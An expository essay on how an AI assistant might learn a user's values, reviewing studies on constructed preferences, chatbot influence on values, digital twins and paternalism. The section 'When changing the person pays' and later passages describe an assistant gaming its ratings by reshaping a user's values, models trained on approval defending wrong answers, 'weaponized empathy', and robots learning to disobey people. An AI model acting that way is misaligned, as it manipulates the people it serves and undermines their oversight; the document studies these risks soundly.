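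The researchers looked for all of these in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same content at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as absent preferences, including a rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the constructed cases, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. Most of the remaining cases looked like careless reading.

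These proportions don't show how common each problem is, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also classified the cases partly by their content, reasoning that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how often answers hold up. People rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, and three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. In 70.8% of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other. In 16.7%, they were more than 30 points apart, and one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. People's background and personality explained little of how inconsistent they were, so the assistant would have to test Ana's answers to learn how firm they are, rather than infer it from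 general facts about her.

### Values that vary with the listener

People may also give different answers to different listeners without inventing any of them. Ana probably talks to her manager about duty and to her brother about family. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) studied this variation in 79 chat logs from 18 people. A language model rated each conversation for Schwartz's ten basic values, such as achievement, security and benevolence, and the researchers built a separate profile for each of a person's relationships.

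The profiles did differ. A program using them matched new conversations to the right relationship 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance. Participants had also been asked beforehand in which of two relationships they showed more of a particular value. When they chose one, they agreed with the system 71.2% of the time. That figure probably overstates the system's accuracy, because the researchers asked only about the largest differences it had found.

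One participant had led one group project and been an ordinary member of another. His messages to the first group showed more concern with power and less with benevolence than those to the second, which he attributed to what each project required of him. He may have cared about the same things in both projects but had different occasions to express them. The model also made mistakes. For instance, it took a joke between a participant and his mother literally.

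Koo and colleagues don't treat any of the profiles as more authentic than the others. This makes sense if the aim is to describe someone, but an assistant that books Ana's Saturdays can't follow the profile from the ward and the one from her family at once. One participant suggested that the values that changed between her relationships described how she treated different people, while those that stayed the same described her. That is a reasonable starting point, although a value may stay the same only because none of the relationships tested it.

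### What talking to an AI does to the answer

The assistant is another listener, and it may affect Ana's answers even if it tries to be neutral. *Deflecting the Value Compass* reports an experiment with 200 American adults. In each of three rounds, they read a dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote advice for that person, and completed a questionnaire about their own values. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation.

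In the second round, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text about the same dilemma. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything, and named no values in the instructions.

After the conversations, people put more weight on personal values relative to social ones. Compared with the group that read the fixed text, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), depending on the chatbot. Most of the shift came from higher scores for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, while concern for others hardly fell. By the end of the third round, which took about six minutes and involved no chatbot, the difference between the groups had disappeared.

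The conversations took longer than reading the text, so part of the shift may have come from extra time to think. Participants were also advising strangers, and the effect could be larger or smaller when people discuss their own lives. How favourably participants rated the chatbot did not reliably predict how much they shifted, so Ana could consider a conversation fair and still leave with different priorities.

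Even a shift that lasts a few minutes could matter, because the assistant could record Ana's answer during those minutes and rely on it for a year. The researchers suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, or again later. Deliberate influence can last longer. The researchers cite a 30-minute exercise whose effects on people's values were still detectable after four weeks, and an experiment in which a five-minute chat with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks.

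*Deflecting the Value Compass* suggests that people moved towards personal values because commercial language models lean towards the values of Western, educated and wealthy societies. The experiment didn't test this explanation. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) examined which values three open models expressed over ten turns of conversation. Left alone, all three favoured self-direction over security, which fits the explanation. But they also favoured universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) over power, whereas the people in the first study's experiment moved towards self-enhancement. The two studies used different models, so the conflict isn't decisive, but people may not simply absorb whatever a model favours.

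Liscio and colleagues also pushed an assistant towards one value, using instructions or changes to the model's internal activity, while a second language model played a user who favoured the opposite value. In 39 of 48 comparisons, the side that matched the assistant's original leaning prevailed on average over the conversation. Success was often brief. In one set of conversations, where the assistant was pushed towards self-direction and the user favoured security, the assistant's lead for self-direction was 2.1 on the researchers' scale in the first reply, but fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second and stayed there.

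If Ana values security and tells her assistant to plan accordingly, the assistant might therefore do so at first, then drift back towards encouraging her independence. However, the study involved no real users and measured only the values the assistant expressed. It shows that an assistant may not stay neutral or faithful to what a user tells it, but not that Ana would change her mind as a result.

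### When changing the person pays

These influences were side effects, but training could reward an assistant for producing them. In the cooperative game that gives a robot a self-interested reason to ask, the person's values, θ, are fixed before play begins, so the robot can do better only by learning θ. If the person's values can change, and the system's reward is the rating she gives at the end, it can also increase its reward by changing her until she likes what it can provide.

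Suppose a visit is worth 2 to Ana and a shift is worth 1, and the assistant can find cover for only half of her Saturdays. If it finds all the cover it can, her Saturdays are worth 1.5 on average. Alternatively, it could keep mentioning how much the ward depends on her until a shift is worth 2 to her and a visit 1, then book a shift every week, making each Saturday worth 2. If Ana rates her months honestly, the second approach gets better ratings, even though each Saturday is now worth only 1 by the values she started with.

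An assistant could learn to do this without anyone designing it to. In the study by Wen and colleagues, training a model on people's approval taught it to defend wrong answers, and such training could likewise teach an assistant to steer the conversation. The two-week change in moral judgements shows that a chatbot can also change what people think is right when instructed to. Together, these results make it reasonable to worry that an assistant could change someone's values to get better ratings, though neither shows this happening.

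Asking for the rating later, as with shoppers who had misjudged a product, would not solve this problem, because Ana isn't mistaken about what happened to her Saturdays and her later rating would still reflect her new values. The developers could score the assistant against the values she stated at the beginning, but then it would have no incentive to adapt when she changed her mind for good reasons. To avoid both problems, someone has to decide which changes in her values count as her own.

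### Testing whether a value is stable

Someone who believes in stable values can accept most of these findings. The two bets differed by one cent in average value, so even a small influence could change which one seemed better, and the same students would presumably have agreed that winning more is better than winning less. The effect of talking to a chatbot wore off within minutes, as we would expect if the conversation had briefly disturbed existing priorities. *Deflecting the Value Compass* itself accepts that people's broader ranking of values usually changes only over years.

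This reply is convincing about the things Ana has cared about for years, such as her father and her financial security, but less so about how she would trade one off against the other. She may be firmly attached to both and still work out the trade-off anew each time someone asks.

The assistant can test whether a particular answer is stable. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time, survive changes of wording, fit with the person's related attitudes and predict what the person does. The assistant could ask Ana the same question again a month later, or ask it in different words, for instance about "keeping Saturday free" and then about "turning down the shift". It could also use opposite framings, beginning one question with how lonely her father has been and another with how much the ward is paying.

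The table uses invented percentages to show how four versions of Ana might respond. The last column gives the chance that she would answer the same way if the assistant repeated a question word for word.

| Ana's preference for visits | Picks the visit when the question starts with her father | Picks the visit when it starts with the pay | Picks the visit overall | Same answer to a repeated question |
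|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 95% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| Weak | 75% | 75% | 75% | 63% |
| Constructed | 90% | 10% | 50% | 82% |
| Absent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Repeating the question would make the constructed preference look almost as firm as the settled one, and firmer than the weak one. The student with the two bets would have passed such a test, because he chose the safe bet and priced it at 400 all three times. Only the opposite framings expose the difference. Pooling the answers hides it, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them would give the visit and the shift equal worth in both of the last two rows.

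Ana would also pick the visit half the time if she were evenly torn. The assistant could distinguish this from having no preference by offering her much more pay for the shift. The increase should tip her towards the shift if she is torn, but make little difference if she is answering at random.

These tests require a lot of patience from Ana. The assistant would need roughly 20 answers to be fairly sure that a 75% preference for the visit was real, because someone answering at random would pick the visit at least 15 times out of 20 about 2% of the time. Ana would soon remember her last answer and might repeat it to be consistent. Detecting a strong framing effect takes far fewer questions, so the assistant might do better to ask an important question in two opposite framings than to ask it repeatedly.

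Asking can also make a person's answers consistent. People in the experiments with faces later chose in line with answers they had never given, so a later test could have confirmed a preference the experimenter had planted. If the assistant persuades Ana that the ward needs her, she may give the same answer a month later, however the question is worded. A record of what she said before the conversation would at least show that her answer had changed.

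A person can also answer consistently while understanding the question differently from the assistant. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and that each can apply their own meaning consistently. Ana might say every time that her father matters more than the pay, and mean that she would feel guiltier about neglecting him. The assistant can discover such differences by asking people how they understood the question, but not by repeating it.

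## Which source better predicts a person's decisions

Ana's answers may stay the same when the assistant rewords its questions and still predict her decisions poorly. To find out which information predicts people best, researchers hold back some of a person's answers and have a language model predict them. They might give the model an interview with the person, a questionnaire, a few demographic facts or a record of past behaviour. It is hard to tell whether these simulations, called digital twins, capture how one person differs from others.

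### Two yardsticks

People don't always agree with themselves, so we shouldn't expect a model to agree with them every time. Researchers often ask people the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and report:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the model gets right / share of answers the person repeats

A score of 1 means the model predicts a person's answers as well as the person repeats them when asked again. How often people repeat their answers depends on the question. Hout and Hastings (2016) examined the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and found that answers about facts such as religion were generally more reliable than answers about opinions. They also warn that real changes in people's lives, for instance during the recession of 2007–2009, can look like unreliable answers.

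A model can score above 1. Suppose Ana picks the visit three times in four, and each choice is independent of the last. She then gives the same answer twice 63% of the time. A model that always predicts the visit is right 75% of the time, so it scores 1.2.

The other baseline is to predict the majority answer for everyone. Suppose ten nurses are deciding whether to give up a free Saturday when the ward is short-staffed. Eight say yes, Ana and one colleague say no, and each would repeat their answer 90% of the time. A model that predicts yes for everyone is right about eight of them, which gives it a normalised accuracy of 0.89 (0.8 divided by 0.9). It gets this high score without using any information about the individual nurses, and would predict yes for Ana whatever she was like.

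Matching a group's overall split doesn't show that a model can predict individuals either. If a second model correctly predicts eight yeses and two noes but gives both noes to the wrong nurses, it is right about only six of the ten. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that randomly shuffling predictions among people would leave the averages unchanged but remove all information about individuals. In their tests, digital twins often reproduced average results while revealing little about who differed from the average.

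### Interviews, questionnaires and demographics

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and their views on social issues. A language model then read each transcript and answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey as that person. Its answers matched the person's own 68.85% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85.

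*LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, a later version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, compares several sources on the same survey questions. It scores models' accuracy as a percentage of the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Models given a two-hour interview scored 83%, those given questionnaire answers 82%, those given both 86%, and those given only demographic facts 74%. The interview and the questionnaires were about equally useful, and both were clearly better than demographics. If people still repeat about 81% of their answers, the interview's advantage over demographics is roughly seven more correct predictions per 100 questions.

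An interview shorter than two hours might give most of that advantage. In the 2024 version, a randomly chosen fifth of the transcript still gave a normalised accuracy of 0.79, and a bullet-point summary gave 0.83. The model evidently relied more on what people said about themselves than on how they said it.

However, the interview and the survey covered some of the same topics, such as politics and family. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, suspect that part of the gain comes from this overlap. Park and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using an interview script that sociologists had written for another project. But discussing the police for ten minutes probably still makes a person's answers to survey questions about crime easier to predict.

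Most of the survey's questions are also about attitudes. The closest test of decisions in the 2024 version was a set of games played for real money, in which people chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. In these games, the model's errors were not detectably smaller with the interview than with demographics. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told Scientific American, for *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next*, that two hours seem to be enough to get a sense of someone's attitudes but come nowhere near capturing the whole person.

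### What 500 answers add

Olivier Toubia and colleagues published Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, values and economic preferences. According to Wang and colleagues, twins built from these answers had an average accuracy of 71.7% on questions the researchers had held back, or about 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again. This is close to Park and colleagues' result, but the researchers did not compare the twins with models given less information about each person.

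Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made that comparison. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or apply for a job. They scored each prediction by its distance from the person's answer:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers / length of the scale)

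If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83.

| What the model knew | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629 because this measure gives a lot of credit for near misses. A model given no information about the person closes 28% of the gap between that score and a perfect one, and a model given all 500 answers closes 32%. The difference between twins given all 500 answers and twins given only demographics is small enough to be due to chance.

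The correlations show an improvement that the accuracy figures don't. They measure whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers. Squared, they give the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for, about 4% for the full twins and 2% for the demographic ones. So the extra answers did contain information about individuals, but the predictions reflected very little of it.

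Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues explain that Park's team calculated them across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by knowing which questions most people answer the same way. For example, it might correctly predict that Ana prefers paid holidays to unpaid overtime without being able to tell her from any other nurse.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's. Some narrowing is sensible, because a model that knows little about someone is most accurate when it guesses near the average. But an assistant using such a twin would treat Ana as more typical than she is. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins relied on stereotypes and were more rational than the people they imitated.

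These results conflict with Park and colleagues' less than they appear to, because the subjects differed. Park and colleagues predicted social attitudes from conversations that included social attitudes. The 19 new studies covered subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and storytelling, which may have had little to do with the original 500 questions. A source seems to predict a decision best when the two are close in subject.

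### Which parts of a person's history help

*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) divided the survey histories of 100 people from Twin-2K-500 into three parts, covering who the person is, how they make decisions and what they value. Adding the values part to the other two improved accuracy by 1.4 percentage points with one model and 1.2 with another. Adding the decision-making part brought no clear overall gain.

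Almost all of the improvement came from questions about whether people would buy products at various prices, and the part about values included what they had said they would pay for other things. The model may have needed only information about how careful each person was with money, so the improvement may not show that learning people's values works better than modelling their psychology.

A person's history helps less when it is less relevant to what is being predicted. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. Models given the posts did not consistently do better than models given none, or than guesses drawn from how people in general score. Predictions were worst for people with unusually high or low scores, and adding more posts did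 not reliably help. Most of the models were older ones, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer models may predict better from the same posts.

In the study by Bhatia and colleagues, people's ratings of similar dilemmas predicted a new rating much better than their age and gender did. For Ana's assistant, records of a few times she had to choose between the ward and her father are probably more useful than years of unrelated messages.

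### What an hour of interview missed

Su and colleagues tested how well interviews predict decisions more like Ana's. A language model asked 46 adults ten open questions on topics such as their fears, their relationships and times when their values had conflicted. Participants typed their answers, and the model asked three to five follow-up questions based on them. After about an hour, participants moved on to 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict their responses.

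Predictions made with the full transcript were right 40.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% for predictions made with no information about the person and 40.7% for always choosing the most common answer among the other participants. Leaving out the follow-up questions or replacing the transcript with a summary made little difference. There were few participants, most of them in their twenties, but the data rule out a gain of more than about four percentage points from using the transcript rather than no information.

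Su and colleagues then checked whether the interviews lacked the information needed to predict people's answers or GPT-5 had failed to use it correctly. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the transcripts and classified the 453 wrong predictions on multiple-choice questions. In 85% of cases, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the others. It judged that GPT-5 had overlooked useful evidence in 4% of cases, failed to combine several remarks in another 4%, and misinterpreted the evidence in 7%.

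The auditor had the right answers, which could have influenced what it counted as evidence. Under its rules, a transcript that pointed towards GPT-5's wrong answer also counted as lacking evidence. The 85% therefore includes misleading interviews as well as ones that had no relevant evidence.

To avoid hindsight bias, the researchers repeated the search with an auditor that saw neither the answers nor the predictions. It found relevant evidence for 52% of the 782 combinations of person and question, but in only nine did the person say explicitly what they would do in that kind of situation. Where there was evidence, the person chose the option it favoured 35% of the time. The majority answer was right for 48% of the same combinations, so a careful reader would have predicted better by ignoring the transcript and guessing the majority answer. A model from a different company reached similar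 conclusions in both audits, but no human checked either audit.

Su and colleagues argue that the interviews drew out people's general dispositions but rarely the rules they use to settle a particular conflict. For example, Ana might tell the interviewer that family matters to her and that she hates letting people down. On a Saturday when the ward is short-staffed and her father is expecting her, both remarks are relevant, but they favour opposite choices.

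The same transcripts did contain information about personality. When allowed two guesses at each participant's Myers–Briggs type, from a popular set of 16 personality types, GPT-5 was right for 33% of participants using the ten main answers and 54% when it also had the follow-ups. This is weak evidence that interviews can reveal what someone is like without revealing what they will decide, because the follow-ups barely improved predictions of the Big Five, the five traits psychologists more often use to describe personality.

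When GPT-5 misinterpreted useful evidence, it tended to predict that people would follow rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation. For example, it predicted that people would talk things through with a friend who kept cancelling plans, but participants had chosen to set a limit or pull away. A twin with this bias might predict that Ana would find a compromise that suited both her father and the ward on a day when she turned off her phone instead.

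### Whether the missing information existed

Su and colleagues did not ask participants to answer the dilemmas again later, so their consistency is unknown. If people would have repeated only half of their answers, an accuracy of 40% gives a normalised score of 0.8, and a better interview could have added little. If they would have repeated 80%, the score is 0.5, and the interviews missed a great deal. The comparison with the two baselines holds either way, because every method had to predict the same answers. It is unclear whether the interviewer failed to ask about people's decision rules or whether people had none.

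Ten of the study's questions formed five pairs that posed the same trade-off in different forms, such as whether to help people nearby or far away, asked once as a choice and once as a rating. Participants took the same side in both versions only 33% of the time. Based on the study's scoring method, random answers would have matched about 29% of the time.

We would expect this if people were constructing many of their answers on the spot. However, the two versions in a pair also differed in their details, so someone might have had good reason to treat them differently. Only a retest with the original wording could show how often people would repeat their answers.

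### Whether the interviewer should adapt

Su and colleagues tested whether predictions are better when a human interviewer follows up on whatever seems interesting than when the follow-up questions are fixed. For this test, 26 of their participants also answered four follow-up questions that were the same for everyone, including one about a time when they had to choose between what they wanted and what someone close to them needed. Predictions were right 40.2% of the time with the tailored follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

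Deng and colleagues found the same in a larger, preregistered study, with the analysis plan published beforehand. They interviewed American homeowners about buying windows and doors. An AI interviewer questioned 139 of them, adapting to their answers, and another 154 recorded spoken answers to fixed open questions. The researchers built twins from both sets of interviews and used the twins to predict how each person would react to real advertisements.

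The twins built from interviews did better than those built only from demographics, but the interview twins also had the person's answers to several questionnaires, which may explain some of the gain. Twins from the adaptive interviews did no better than twins from the fixed ones, though the adaptive interviews were longer and covered more themes in more depth.

The extra material from the adaptive interviews did, however, reveal more of customers' needs for the same budget. Similarly, Blair and colleagues' dialogue system was most helpful when people had considerations that nobody had listed in advance. An adaptive interview with Ana might therefore reveal that she avoids one colleague, which no standard questionnaire would ask about. The interviewer would still have to find out how much that matters to her when the ward is paying double.

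### Abstract values and concrete situations

Questionnaires about values have a similar weakness. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) collected questionnaires from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants also chose realistic situations they thought mattered in their culture, then said which values should take priority in each and how they would respond.

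People's general value profiles were only weakly related to the priorities they set in particular situations, and those priorities could reverse from one topic to another. For example, someone might rank loyalty above independence in family decisions but do the reverse at work. Priorities were more alike within a single topic and community, which suggests that what the assistant learns about one family decision may carry over to the next.

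Yao and colleagues also found that people could give similar answers for different reasons, so a twin that had learned only the answers could make wrong predictions when circumstances changed. The researchers were mainly comparing cultures, so their results are better evidence of how values vary with the situation than of how well anyone could predict a single person.

### Questions closer to the decision

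If general self-descriptions don't settle particular conflicts, an interviewer needs to ask about conflicts like the ones the assistant will face. Su and colleagues suggest using short scenarios that force a trade-off under a stated constraint, and asking what people have done rather than what they would ideally do. The assistant could ask Ana about the last time the ward needed her on a day she had promised to her father, instead of asking what she values most. It could then ask what she did, whether she would have done the same for ordinary pay, and what would have changed if he had been ill. It should ask separately about money, her colleagues and her studies, because her priorities may differ between them.

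This advice is plausible but mostly untested. The four fixed questions in Su and colleagues' study were a step in this direction, but GPT-5 often cited the answers without becoming more accurate. Deng and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Their twins predicted people's ratings better when each had its person's response to one similar task, such as another advertisement.

The more closely the questions resemble the decision, though, the less the assistant has to understand about the person to predict it. If it has asked Ana what she would do on a Saturday when the ward is short-staffed, it can predict what she will do mostly by looking up her answer. A harder test would be whether her answers also help predict a different kind of decision, such as whether she will take a job nearer her father's home.

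### What a correct prediction leaves open

Nearly all of these studies scored models on what people said about their attitudes, a hypothetical dilemma or an advertisement. Only the games for money tested what people did when something was at stake. None of the studies tested whether people would endorse their answers after reflection. Retesting doesn't address this, because if Ana is wrong about the rent, she will probably give the same answer two weeks later, and a twin that reproduces it will be scored as correct.

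A model can predict Ana's decisions more accurately by learning something about her that she would rather change. A model that always predicts a shift is right about 16 of her 20 Saturdays, while one that has learned that she works whenever her manager calls is right about all 20. But that accuracy gives the assistant no reason to accept the next shift for her, because the model would be just as accurate if she regretted every shift.

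## What to do when the person and the model disagree

A model that predicts every one of Ana's shifts may imply that she puts pay first, while she says that she puts her father first. The assistant can weigh both kinds of evidence with Bayes' rule, but the result depends on what it assumes about how Ana makes decisions, which is what is in dispute.

### Combining the evidence

Suppose the assistant starts with even odds between "visits first" and "pay first", and treats the Saturdays as independent of one another. It assumes that Ana would work on 80% of Saturdays if she put pay first, and on 30% if she put visits first. Her 16 shifts and 4 visits then multiply the odds in favour of "pay first" by

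(0.8 / 0.3)¹⁶ × (0.2 / 0.7)⁴ ≈ 44,000

Ana now says that her father matters more to her than pay. The assistant assumes that she would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true, and with probability 0.5 even if she put pay first, because it sounds better. Her statement therefore divides the odds that she puts pay first by 1.8, to about 24,000 to 1, which hardly changes the assistant's conclusion.

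But if Ana gives in when her manager calls, she might work on 75% of Saturdays even though she puts visits first. The same record then favours "pay first" by only 1.15 to 1. Her statement has the same weight as before, but it now outweighs the record, so the probability of "visits first" is 61%.

| How often Ana would work if she put visits first | Odds for "pay first" from the record | Chance of "visits first" after her word |
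|---|---|---|
| 30% of Saturdays | 44,000 to 1 | 0.004% |
| 50% of Saturdays | 47 to 1 | 4% |
| 75% of Saturdays | 1.15 to 1 | 61% |

The assistant doesn't have to commit to one row. Suppose it thinks that if Ana puts visits first, there is a 10% chance she gives in to pressure and works 75% of the time, and a 90% chance she works 30% of the time. The record then favours "pay first" by about 12 to 1, and what she says raises the chance of "visits first" to 14%. Even a small allowance for pressure keeps the assistant from being nearly certain that she puts pay first. However, someone has to choose the 10%. A longer rota would not settle that number, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that either set of values can fit any record, given a suitable decision model.

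The other figures can be disputed too. If Ana and her manager settle four Saturdays at a time, the record contains 5 decisions, not 20, and the ratio of 44,000 to 1 falls to about 14 to 1. If she would name her father regardless of what she valued, her answer is no evidence of her values. If the probability that she would name him falsely were only 0.1, for example, the 61% would become 89%. Anyone who builds such an assistant therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, how much Ana's testimony can count.

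### Proposing a reading for the person to confirm

Developers could avoid choosing these figures by having the assistant propose an interpretation and letting Ana confirm or reject it. In their month-long chatbot study, Yun and colleagues also tested how the 20 participants, all in their twenties, responded to such proposals. They instructed the chatbot to chat like a good friend and didn't mention values in its instructions. A language model then extracted 2,207 topics from the logs, a few messages at a time, and placed them on a map of each person's life. It also answered the values questionnaire as each participant, giving a reason for every answer.

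The model's answers matched the person's own 30% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 64% of the time. Two people answering at random would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. Yet 18 of the 20 participants agreed that the map of topics was accurate. When they compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one drawn from their own questionnaire to the one drawn from the model's answers. People can evidently approve of a description of themselves when they see it alone, yet prefer another when they can compare the two.

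Some participants changed their minds after reading the model's reasons. One man had given 5 out of 6 to the importance of a secure and stable country. The model's score was 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about it. The subject had never come up in his chats, but he agreed with the explanation. The researchers treat this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Other participants resisted. One laughed when he saw his cheap kebab lunch used as evidence that wealth didn't matter to him. Others realised that they had misread the questionnaire, so the model's version was sometimes a real correction. It is therefore hard to tell whether someone who adopts the model's answer has corrected a mistake or given up a true belief about themselves.

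People also tend to accept vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. In a classroom demonstration in the 1940s, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, which each believed was written for them individually. On average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. If the assistant tells Ana that she cares deeply about her family but sometimes feels torn by other duties, she will probably agree, but so would most nurses.

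One comparison by Yun and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of the Barnum effect, though they didn't set out to measure it. Participants read unlabelled answers to five questions, such as what the wealthy owe to society, and rated how much each answer sounded like them. Answers based on a person's chats scored between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 6. Answers based on random values still scored between 3.4 and 3.7, and some participants said these were pleasant or general enough to suit anybody. One man gave 6 both to an answer written to sound like him and to one written to express opposite views, and said that the two didn't contradict each other. Only the difference of a point or so between the chat-based and random answers shows that the model had learned something about the individual.

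Suppose Ana would accept a correct reading 90% of the time and a wrong but flattering one 60% of the time. If the assistant starts out 50% confident in a reading, its confidence should rise only to 60% if she accepts it, but fall to 20% if she rejects it. A "no" is therefore much stronger evidence than a "yes". The assistant could make her "yes" more informative by also showing her the opposite reading, or by proposing something specific enough to be wrong, such as that she would turn down £300 to see her father on an ordinary Saturday.

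Yun and colleagues also warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses the appearance of understanding someone to steer their behaviour or draw information out of them. They argue that people have learned to detect ulterior motives in one another from faces and tone of voice, which a chatbot doesn't provide. A system could reflect someone's values perfectly and still act against their interests. An assistant whose maker profited from filled shifts might truthfully tell Ana, just before the manager called, that she hates letting colleagues down.

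The researchers recommend adding friction by having the system give reasons against its reading as well as for it, show how uncertain it is, link to the messages it relied on, and sometimes ask for the person's view first. They haven't tested whether this works. Asking first seems most useful for Ana, because the assistant would have a record of her own explanation from before it suggested another.

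### Deferring to the person

If Ana still disagrees with the model after all this, the assistant needs a rule for which to follow. One option is to do as she says, which the assistant can do without believing that she describes herself accurately. She has to live with the result, and her sincere answer is partly a decision about what will count for her. Even if the model were better evidence about her, that wouldn't justify using it to overrule her.

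A robot with an accurate model of an error-prone person can do better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues show that the more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot gains in the long run from disobeying. But an error-prone person's orders also reveal less about what they want, so the robot takes longest to learn someone's preferences when it has most to gain from overruling them.

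In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robots obeyed less as they learned, until they followed only the orders that were in fact best. How soon a robot starts to disobey depends on how it learns. One that adopts whichever values make the person's orders most likely will follow the first order it receives, as long as some set of values would make that order the best choice. Its behaviour also doesn't change if it misjudges how often the person makes mistakes. A robot that calculates the theoretically best response has neither property. Milli and colleagues therefore see an advantage in the cruder method, which gives people the benefit of the doubt. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

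The simulated people knew exactly what they wanted and made mistakes at random, whereas Ana's mistakes, if they are mistakes, follow her manager's calls. Suppose that on 16 Saturday mornings, after her manager called, she told the assistant to accept a shift, and on a quiet Thursday she tells it to keep the next Saturday free. An assistant designed to handle only random mistakes would treat the Thursday instruction as the mistake and book the shift, overruling the only instruction she gave without pressure. So a policy of obedience also has to specify which of Ana's instructions to obey when they conflict.

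### Overriding the person for their own good

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend a mild form of paternalism. In their best-known example, the director of a cafeteria knows that customers tend to choose the food she displays most prominently. She can't avoid influencing them, so Thaler and Sunstein think she should arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". They define this by the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

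In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach preference purification. The planner treats inconsistent choices as mistakes, removes the mistakes, and satisfies the preferences that remain. One of their examples is a method that other economists proposed in 2001 for a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient has given inconsistent answers to a survey about hypothetical treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, removes the distortions that the theory describes, such as the extra weight people give to losses, and uses what is left to choose the treatment. An assistant that corrected Ana's rota for her weakness on the phone would be doing much the same, although Ana, unlike the patient, can object.

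Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When two energy companies sell the same product at different prices, someone who picks the more expensive one has presumably made a mistake. Ana's belief about her rent is similar, because her bank balance can show that she is wrong. But most inconsistencies can't be checked against an external standard. In a 1998 experiment, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. The time of day seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but that doesn't tell us whether choosing the apple or choosing the chocolate bar is the mistake.

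Purification assumes that perfect reasoning would settle such questions. To test this, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe with unlimited attention, knowledge, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If those facts don't determine how he should weigh health against enjoyment, he can take whichever is more prominent without making a reasoning error, so Joe's inconsistency may not be an error either. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats people as if each had an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no general reason to think such preferences exist.

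In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden respond to the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Hausman thinks that if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can say that fruit serves what matters more to him without imagining anyone inside him. They reply that Joe may also care about small pleasures and think that life should have room for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted bringing too little money to buy it. If we asked Joe which of these moments represents his true self, his answer might depend on where he was at the time.

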